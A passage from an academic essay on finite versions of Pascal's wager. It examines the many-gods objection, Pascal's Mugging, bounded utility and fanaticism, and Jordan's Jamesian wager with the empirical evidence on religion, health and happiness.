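Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober pressed this point in *Betting Against Pascal's Wager* (1994). They contrast Pascal's theology with X-theology, which says that theists are punished after death and atheists rewarded. As Jordan reports their argument, belief is the better bet with finite utilities only if it is more probable that God exists and Pascal's theology is true than that X-theology is true. They add that the wager is supposed to work for people who think God very improbable. For such people the first probability is tiny even if Pascal is right about God's character,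 so it could easily be smaller than the second.

The last step is less damaging than it looks, because anyone who finds gods improbable should also lower the probability of X-theology if it describes a god. Dividing both p and q by ten makes the required reward roughly ten times larger, but p is still greater than q if it was before. The comparison between p and q therefore depends on which kind of god would be more likely if there were one.

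Mougin and Sober also object that the wager is fragile, meaning that a slight change to a background assumption can reverse its conclusion. Jordan answers that a finite wager is as robust as many ordinary decisions in which one outcome would be far worse than the rest, such as the decision to act against global warming before the evidence is conclusive. Whether he is right depends on q. Doubling q from 0.0001 to 0.0002 raises the threshold only from 1,110 to about 1,250, but raising it from 0.0009 to 0.001 leaves no finite reward large enough to justify belief. The climate comparison fits the case where q is small, because hardly anyone thinks that cutting emissions is almost as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one.

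So Jordan needs a reason to keep q small. He argues that most people would have to revise many of their other beliefs to adopt X-theology or become Druids, whereas theism is already a live possibility for them. He even lets people assign zero probability to a theology that has nothing but logical possibility in its favor, just as someone may be certain that she had parents. Some philosophers object that a person with such certainties would accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money, but Jordan thinks only a nearly omniscient bookmaker could take advantage of this. The finite wager doesn't need these zero probabilities, because it still works if deviant gods are possible but clearly less probable than their rivals.

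He also suggests that a god who rewarded and punished contrary to our sense of fairness would be untrustworthy, so nobody should count on the reward. This argument works against a god who damns people for sincere devotion, but less well against one who rewards people for refusing to believe without evidence, which many unbelievers would consider fair.

William James raised a different doubt, that God might not reward people who come to believe for mercenary reasons. If half of the 0.001 probability belongs to a god who rewards neither the wagerer nor the unbeliever, the threshold doubles from 999 to 1,998. This weakens the finite wager much less than a deviant god of the same probability would, because unbelief still earns no reward.

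Rota's version is the safest here. When p is exactly one-half and q is less than that, (1 − p − q) and (p − q) are equal, so salvation only has to be worth more than a secular life. This holds for any collection of rivals that leaves atheism some probability. Koons (2017), reviewing Rota's book *Taking Pascal's Wager*, complained that Rota doesn't sufficiently emphasize how enormously theology raises the stakes. Higher stakes would let Rota address people with much lower credences, but anyone whose credence is below one-half would have to ask how probable the deviant gods are.

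Gods may also offer rewards of different sizes. A god with a probability of one in a thousand and a reward of 10,000 adds 10 to the expected utility of following him, while a god with a probability of one in a million and a reward of 20 million adds 20. A wagerer who treats rewards as finite should therefore prefer the less probable religion, and any new prophet can make his religion the better bet by promising a large enough reward.

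### The mugger's offer

Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), which develops a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this difficulty with a street robbery. A mugger with no weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will deliver, so the offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, and he hands over the wallet.

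The story involves no infinite quantity. Hájek and Jackson point out that the problem arises even without a mugger. Any stranger in a stadium might have the same powers, so Pascal should go up to people and offer them his wallet. Some strangers might also punish him for it, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. Hiller and Hansen propose that for every mugger who would reward payment there is another who would reward refusal. If the two are equally probable, they cancel out, just as a deviant god cancels the God of the wager when q equals p. Pascal could then keep his wallet, but this assumes a symmetry that a defender of the wager can't accept in the religious case.

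Another way for Pascal to keep his wallet is to deny that 1,000 quadrillion happy days are so much better than a few million. Bostrom's Pascal values each extra happy day equally, however many he already has. Russell Hardin and James Joyce hold that utility is bounded, meaning that it can never exceed some finite number. If Pascal's limit is the value of a million ordinary happy days, the mugger's offer is worth at most a ten-billionth of a day. Continuity rules out infinite utilities but allows finite ones to increase forever, so it doesn't settle whether utility is bounded. Peter Fishburn and others have defended unbounded utility.

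A bound on how much a reward can be worth limits the finite wager to people who give God a high enough probability. If nothing can be worth more than 10,000 secular lives, then in the simple table with one god, the wager works for people who give God a probability above 1 in 10,001. Hájek's argument about a finite audience then succeeds only if nobody's positive probability falls below that threshold.

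A third response concerns the probability instead of the prize. Nicholas J. J. Smith proposed in 2014 that in any lottery there is some positive probability below which a rational person need not consider an outcome. Naturalists and mathematicians have discussed similar ideas since Buffon in the eighteenth century. Smith's principle permits ignoring such outcomes but doesn't require it, so someone with a small enough p may either disregard God or wager. That permission alone would defeat the claim that rationality requires the wager. But the principle sets no specific threshold, and few people would choose one high enough to cover the 0.001 of the earlier example, since people buy insurance against less likely events.

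Ignoring probabilities below a threshold also makes the result depend on how the possibilities are divided. A person might give the gods who reward unbelief a total probability large enough to matter, yet divide it among so many gods that each falls below the threshold. If each may be ignored separately, the whole group drops out of the calculation. Someone could dismiss Christianity in the same way by dividing it into enough denominations.

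The mugger's offer may seem ridiculous because it is far-fetched, not because its probability is so small. Hájek and Jackson take an example from Patrick Kaczmarek's work, in which a warlord will release a medicine that could save millions of lives if she gets your wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Giving her the wallet seems much more reasonable than giving it to the mugger, even though snow there is extremely unlikely. Several philosophers have therefore suggested ignoring far-fetched possibilities, whatever their exact probability. Most attempts to make this precise have led to new paradoxes. Ignoring such possibilities would also return the religious dispute to a familiar disagreement, since a believer and an atheist are likely to disagree about whether God's existence is far-fetched.

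Petra Kosonen argues that people who ignore small probabilities altogether are open to money pumps, series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. In a simpler case, someone who ignores every chance below one in a thousand will accept a 0.0009 chance of losing a house in return for a dollar. After a thousand such bets, the chance of having lost the house is about 59%. Those who would ignore the small probability that God exists can reply that the wager happens only once, but they would then need a rule that treats a single choice differently from a series.

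### Fanaticism

The mugger's argument depends on a principle that philosophers call fanaticism, which holds that for any sure finite good and any positive probability, some larger finite good at that probability is better. Rota's argument doesn't depend on this principle, and neither does a wager at a probability of 0.001. Hájek's version comes much closer to depending on it, because the reward must be large enough for the most sceptical person in the audience, however small a probability that person assigns to God's existence.

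Fanaticism is hard to deny, even though it sounds absurd. If we take a certain good, reduce its probability by 1%, and make the prize ten times as large, the new gamble seems better. After 688 such steps, the probability is below 0.001. If each gamble is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the certain good. The steps can continue until the probability is as small as one likes. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, develop this kind of reasoning into a trilemma. One must be reckless and accept the conclusion, be timid and hold that at some point no increase in the prize could make up for a slightly smaller chance of winning it, or give up transitivity.

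Bounded utility is a timid view, and it requires extreme caution near the limit. Suppose nothing can be worth more than 10,000, and someone has an even chance of a heaven worth 9,999. On this view, they should refuse to trade it for a 0.4999 chance of a better heaven, however wonderful. Beckstead and Thomas find such extreme caution implausible for many kinds of goods, and note that even timid views recommend some counterintuitive long shots.

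Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) concludes that fanaticism is more plausible than rejecting it. Those who reject it must turn down attractive trade-offs, and must either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let a minute difference in probability outweigh an astronomical difference in value. Their rankings will also depend on remote events nobody can affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. For example, if a view caps the total value of the world, the happiness of the ancient Egyptians helps determine how close the world already is to the cap, and so how much a further good is worth.

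This last objection has less force against the wager. According to a *Summary* of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilkinson's version of the objection assumes that an outcome is better when it contains more total value. Pascal's doubter is thinking about his own happiness, and a limit on how good his own existence can be doesn't make the Egyptians relevant. It might make his own past relevant, so that a happy childhood he has forgotten could affect whether he should gamble on heaven. That is odd, but much less odd than having his decision depend on the lives of the Egyptians. However, the problem of the chain of gambles applies to one person's happiness as much as to the world's.

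The dispute remains open. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, examined one argument from Beckstead and Thomas and one from Wilkinson and found neither persuasive. He calls the situation "unstable", because some plausible principles support fanaticism and others count against it. Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defended the argument from remote events against Russell and Zachary Goodsell. Tarsney (2024), in *Against anti‐fanaticism*, argued that fully satisfying the intuitions against fanaticism requires violating one of three very plausible principles, among them the principle that preferences should not be circular.

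Even if fanaticism were correct, it would not vindicate the finite wager, because the same principle applies to every god. Imagine infinitely many deviant gods. The first has a probability of 0.0005 and offers a reward of 2, and each of the others is half as probable as the one before and twice as generous. Their probabilities add up to only 0.001, but each god adds 0.001 to the expected utility of unbelief, so the total is infinite. The example is structured like the St Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with every toss until a coin lands heads. That game has an infinite expected value, though Hájek and Jackson remark that most people wouldn't pay more than $20 to play it.

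Every reward in the series is finite, but no finite u for the God of the wager is as large as their sum. Anyone who uses Hájek's argument needs a reason to dismiss all such gods while still taking seriously a God with one chance in a trillion of existing. A limit on utility would make the sum finite, but the argument would then no longer work for the most sceptical readers.

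## Jordan's Jamesian wager: the benefits of belief in this life

### Pascal's closing argument

Pascal assures his doubter that "if you lose, you lose nothing" (quoted in Vatican Observatory, 2019). At the end of the same fragment, he adds that the convert will gain in this life too, becoming honest, humble and generous while giving up only some harmful pleasures.

If Pascal is right about this, a religious life is better than a secular one even in a world without God, so f₁ is greater than f₃ in the standard table. Wagering for God then turns out better whether or not God exists, and the dominance rule favors it. The argument doesn't depend on an infinite reward or on how probable God's existence is. It gives even strict atheists a reason to wager, since they too could gain a better life.

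According to Apologetics315's *Book Review* (2018), Rota similarly uses studies in psychology and sociology to argue that commitment to God satisfies the dominance rule. The possibility of a deviant god defeats this argument too, because unbelievers would do better if that god existed. Jeff Jordan therefore looked for a weaker rule that would still favor belief. He named the resulting wager after William James, who had defended the right to believe without sufficient evidence.

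### James on believing without proof

James (1842–1910), an American philosopher and psychologist, wrote "The Will to Believe" in 1896 against the English mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Jordan explains the dispute in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God*. Clifford's rule protects people from error, but James thought it also keeps them from some truths. A joint project may succeed only because each member trusts the others in advance. Someone who demands proof of goodwill before being friendly will make few friends, and so never get it. James thought God might likewise be known only to people who are willing to believe before they have proof.

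James allowed people to choose a belief only when the evidence leaves the question open and the choice is live, momentous and forced. A live choice is between hypotheses the person could seriously believe, and a momentous one has something important at stake. As Jordan explains in *Review of Taking Pascal's Wager*, a choice is forced when refusing to decide has the same practical effect as choosing one of the options.

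Allen Wood objected that any rule about what to believe might shut out some truths, including James's own rule. Jordan replies that James was complaining about rules that shut out two kinds of truth, those that depend on belief and those whose evidence is available only to believers. This is a fair reply, but it defends belief as a route to truth, and Jordan's wager relies on a different part of James's essay, where he says that religious people are "better off even now". James later described the zest and peace that faith can bring. Someone could have these benefits even if the faith were false.

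### The "Next Best Thing" rule

Jordan developed the wager in his 2006 book *Pascal's Wager: Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God*. He accepts a moderate view he calls defeasible evidentialism. People should normally follow the evidence when it favors one side. When it is evenly balanced or indeterminate, they may let the benefits of a belief decide. He allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as a hiker who must jump across a chasm and is more likely to make it if he believes he can.

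Jordan argues that evidence can't be the only thing that matters by imagining extraterrestrials who will destroy the earth unless you take a pill that makes you believe something for which you lack evidence. You would surely be right to take it. Clifford's rule therefore has exceptions, though the example doesn't show that a modest gain in happiness is enough to justify one.

The Jamesian wager therefore applies only when the arguments for and against God's existence are roughly tied. This restriction is puzzling if the wager is purely advice about self-interest, since a happier life is just as attractive to someone who puts God's probability at 0.3. *Prudential Arguments, Naturalized Epistemology, and the Will to Believe* quotes Mougin and Sober making this complaint about James, whose restrictions they found "arbitrary from a pragmatic point of view". Jordan's evidentialism gives him a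 reason for the restriction, but it excludes the atheists whom Pascal's dominance argument might have reached, as well as readers who think the evidence clearly favors God, though they hardly need a wager. Duncan, in *Religion and Secular Utility* (2013), doubts that most philosophers would agree that the arguments are tied.

Duncan sets out the decision in a table with three possibilities. This version keeps f₁ and f₃ for the two earthly lives and, unlike the standard table, treats the loss of salvation as infinitely bad:

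| | No god | Traditional god | Deviant god |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | f₁ | ∞ | −∞ |
| Wager against God | f₃ | −∞ | ∞ |

Both expected utilities come to ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, so the rule of maximizing expected utility gives no advice. Jordan proposes another rule for such cases, which he calls the "Next Best Thing". In a decision under uncertainty, it is rational to choose an option if:

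1. its worst outcome is at least as good as the worst outcome of every alternative;
2. its best outcome is at least as good as the best outcome of every alternative;
3. it has a better outcome than its alternatives in all other cases.

The best outcome is ∞ in both rows and the worst is −∞, so the first two conditions hold. Only the case without a god remains, and if f₁ is greater than f₃, the third condition holds too and it is rational to wager for God. Under the same rule, belief is also better than tossing a coin, because if there is no god the coin gives only an even chance of the better life.

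In *On Joining the Ranks of the Faithful* (2008), Jordan also repeats his case for giving invented deities a probability of zero. If that case succeeded for every deviant god, the third column would disappear and Pascal's original argument would no longer end in a tie. The Jamesian wager is meant to work even for readers who aren't convinced by that case.

In his 2008 review of Jordan's book in *Mind*, Duncan describes a god who gave people reason and approves of those who refuse to believe without evidence. He finds this god about as probable as the traditional Christian one. Jordan makes such a god harder to dismiss by restricting his argument to cases where the evidence is evenly balanced, because a careful reasoner might suspend judgment in those cases.

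### When the deviant god is more probable

The rule compares the best outcomes of each option, regardless of how likely those outcomes are. Suppose someone will draw a ball from an urn of red, blue and white balls. Ticket A pays $1 million on red, nothing on blue and $10 on white. Ticket B pays nothing on red, $1 million on blue and $5 on white. The rule favors A because it pays more on white. That is sensible if you know nothing about the mix of colors. But if the urn holds one red ball, two blue and 97 white, A is worth about $10,010 on average and B about $20,005.

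The same thing happens in the wager if the deviant god is more probable than the traditional one. Suppose that heaven is worth 10,000 secular lives, that missing it brings no further loss, and that religion makes an earthly life 5% better. Believers would get this benefit whichever god existed, as Paul Draper notes in his *Introduction to Section Four* (2008). But unbelief is still the better bet once the deviant god's probability exceeds the traditional god's by more than five in a million. If the reward is infinite and measured by Bartha's method, any excess makes unbelief the better bet.

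Jordan can reply that his rule is for decisions under uncertainty, in which the person has no probabilities to use. This limits the rule to people who can't judge, even roughly, which of the two gods is more likely. Anyone who can judge this has a better guide than the rule. Duncan reports that Jordan himself would break ties between infinite expected utilities by probability, as Schlesinger did.

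Jordan's requirement of an evidential tie doesn't settle the comparison in his favor. If God's existence has a probability of one-half, the deviant god must share the other half with atheism and any other alternatives. But Jordan defines God as omnipotent, omniscient and morally perfect, which leaves open whom God rewards. A morally perfect God might reward honest doubt, so some of the first half may belong to a god who is deviant in the relevant sense. If the traditional god is more probable, the hope of salvation already favors belief, so the benefits in this life aren't needed to break a tie.

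*Is a Jamesian Wager the only safe bet?* (*Archiv für Geschichte der Philosophie*, 2009) argues that the many-gods objection defeats Jordan's wager just as it defeats Pascal's. That is correct for anyone who thinks the deviant god is more probable. For people with no view on which god is more probable, Jordan's rule breaks the tie, provided that belief is better than unbelief in a world without gods.

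Duncan also considers a simpler version that leaves out the afterlife, on the grounds that nobody can know anything about it or that the rival gods cancel out. This version compares only earthly lives, so it avoids infinite utilities. It also depends on whether religion makes those lives better.

### The evidence on health and happiness

Jordan counts belief as the better option if there is no god, provided that believers, on average, report more satisfaction or live longer than unbelievers and do worse on neither measure. He relies heavily on the *Handbook of Religion and Health* (2001), in which Harold Koenig, Michael McCullough and David Larson surveyed earlier research. According to Duncan, 80% of the studies of religion and happiness in their survey found at least one significant positive correlation. People who attended services at least weekly had death rates 25–33% lower than others,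 over follow-up periods of 5 to 28 years.

The first figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it is a count of studies and doesn't show how large the benefit is. A study that makes ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% level also has about a 22% chance of finding at least one positive correlation where none exists. The second figure would matter a great deal if attendance were the cause. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so a death rate 25–33% lower throughout adult life would mean about three to five extra years of life.

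Later studies with better designs support the same conclusion. Li, Stampfer, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Religious Service Attendance With Mortality Among Women*, followed 74,534 American nurses for 16 years. Those who attended services more than once a week had a 33% lower death rate than those who never attended, after adjustment for health and lifestyle. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2022) gave 120 research teams the same data on religion and well-being from more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. All but three teams found that more religious people reported higher well-being. The typical effect was small. Someone one standard deviation more religious than average scored about 0.12 standard deviations higher on well-being.

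Neither study assigned people to religion at random, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the results. Illness can keep people away from church, for example. In *Blind Faith* (2006), Richard Sloan criticized the older research for failing to control for such factors, and found that some researchers had changed their hypotheses to match the data.

Jordan answers that when we can't tell whether religion causes the benefits, prudence recommends acting as if it does, since there is "little if any harm in doing so". But the comparison between f₁ and f₃ is supposed to establish whether the benefits of a religious life outweigh its burdens, so Jordan can't assume that the burdens are small. Someone who would have to give up Sunday mornings, a tenth of their income and perhaps a relationship needs better evidence than a correlation between religion and the benefits.

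Going to church is also different from believing. Attendance brings friends, and may discourage smoking and drinking. Unbelievers can get these benefits elsewhere, though perhaps less easily. Duncan cites Richard Sosis's study of 200 American communes founded in the nineteenth century. After 20 years, 39% of the religious communes still existed, compared with 6% of the secular ones. The religious communes that demanded the greatest sacrifices lasted longest, whereas sacrifice made no difference to the survival of the secular ones. This suggests that shared belief can hold a group together, though the members of a long-lived commune are not necessarily happy.

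Averages are also a poor guide to how a particular person will fare. Most people in these studies didn't take up religion to improve their health, and someone who joins a church for that reason may get less out of it, while others may get much more. Duncan accepts that a person on the brink of suicide, or with a life-ruining addiction, has sufficient reason to adopt a faith if that offers the best chance of recovery.

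### Happiness that rests on a false belief

The Jamesian wager compares the lives of believers and nonbelievers in a world where God does not exist. Even if believers are happier in that world, Duncan thinks their happiness may be worth less because it is based on a false belief. He cites Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user a lifetime of pleasant illusions, and Thomas Nagel's example of a man who is happy because he doesn't know that his friends ridicule him behind his back. Most people would not want either life, however pleasant it felt.

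Even a small discount on happiness based on a false belief could reverse Jordan's result, because he says only that believers are happier "at least slightly". Suppose a secular life contains 100 units of happiness and a religious life 104, of which 20 come directly from religious belief. If happiness based on a false belief is worth 20% less, the believer loses 4 units and the two lives are equally good. Any larger discount makes the secular life better. In the simpler version, which gives God's existence a probability of one-half and ignores the afterlife, the belief is false in only half the cases, so the discount would have to exceed 40%.

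Jordan could point out that the wagerer, unlike someone who steps into Nozick's machine, doesn't know that the belief is false. Duncan answers that we would also pity a woman connected to the machine in her sleep. He is right that her ignorance doesn't restore the missing value. But a reader who thinks only feelings matter to well-being won't discount the benefits of a false belief, and the wager relies on each reader's own values.

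The objection is also weaker against some benefits than others. Duncan sees no reason to discount the extra years that a healthier believer spends with family, or a friendship that began in church. He is more doubtful about happiness that people produce by changing their own beliefs. He imagines a man who has equally good evidence for and against being descended from Alfred the Great. The man likes the idea, so he visits Alfredian sites and fills his house with memorabilia until he believes it. He may be happier, but Duncan wonders whether someone who values contact with reality would live this way.

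### Harms and dogmatism

Jordan's rule requires belief to be better in every case between the best and the worst. Duncan argues that the table should therefore include the possibility that religion does more harm than good, through war or intolerance, for example. Dividing the no-god column in two shows the effect:

| | No god, religion does more good | No god, religion does more harm |
|---|---|---|
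| Wager for God | Better | Worse |
| Wager against God | Worse | Better |

The third condition now fails, and the rule no longer recommends belief. Jordan notes that social science hasn't shown religion to do more harm than good. That would be a good answer if the rule weighed the two cases by their probabilities, but it doesn't. A defender could also say that one convert's effect on wars is negligible, or that the wager concerns only the convert's own good. Jordan can't easily make the second reply, because he claims that belief is rational all things considered, morality included.

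Duncan suggests that Jordan could recommend only an undogmatic faith, on the ground that dogmatic religion does most of the damage. But dogmatic religion may also bring most of the benefits. C. D. Batson and colleagues distinguished people who treat religion as an end in itself from those who treat it as a search for answers. Only the first attitude was associated with less illness and worry. These categories only roughly match dogmatic and undogmatic belief, but the findings suggest that the comforts of religion may depend on certainty.

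This also creates a problem for the evidential tie. Believing only in an all-powerful and perfectly good being involves no congregation or rituals. If the benefits come from living as a Catholic or a Muslim, the arguments for and against that particular religion must be roughly tied. That is much harder to defend than a tie about God's existence, since each religion adds many claims. This is Duncan's most damaging objection because it holds even if everything Jordan says about health and happiness is true.

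### Other religions, and faith without belief

The philosopher John Schellenberg argues in *Jordan's Jamesian Wager* (2008) that Jordan's comparison omits serious alternatives, including religion without a God. Buddhist meditation groups also offer mutual support and an optimistic view of the universe, which are the most likely sources of the benefits Jordan describes. The *Handbook* covers many kinds of spirituality, and Schellenberg says its few studies of non-Western religions show the same results as its other studies.

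Jordan replies by comparing the choice to picking a medical treatment for a child, where you would prefer one with experimental support to one that nobody had tested much. He adds that if other religions do have similar benefits, this is no comfort to an atheist. The second reply is better, because on Schellenberg's account there is already some evidence for the benefits of other religions, and a Buddhist community may suit a particular person better. Jordan describes his wager as ecumenical in any case, leaving people to choose among the established religions. But if a religion without a God would benefit people just as much when God does not exist, his rule gives no reason to prefer belief in God.

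Schellenberg's second alternative concerns the row for unbelief, which includes convinced atheists, people who doubt and hope, and people with what Schellenberg calls faith without belief. Someone with this kind of faith deliberately pictures the world as one in which God exists, assents to that picture and lives by it, while remembering that the evidence is inconclusive. They can join a congregation and share its optimism. Schellenberg thinks they get the same benefits as a believer without deceiving themselves about the evidence, which he thinks Jordan's wagerer must do.

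Jordan denies that self-deception is needed. His wagerer first accepts that God exists, using this as a premise in deciding what to do, and then acts on it until belief follows. People who come to believe in this way can still know that the evidence is balanced. He also argues that Schellenberg's position is unstable, because people who pray and worship for long enough tend to come to believe. Anyone who wanted faith without belief would have to guard against this, which would make a wholehearted religious life difficult.

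Jordan and Schellenberg recommend much the same behavior, but Jordan's wagerer aims at belief and someone with Schellenberg's kind of faith in God does not. If the benefits come from practice and community, as much of the evidence suggests, a person may gain them before believing, or without ever believing. A doubter could then join a congregation for its benefits in this life and leave the question of God's existence open.
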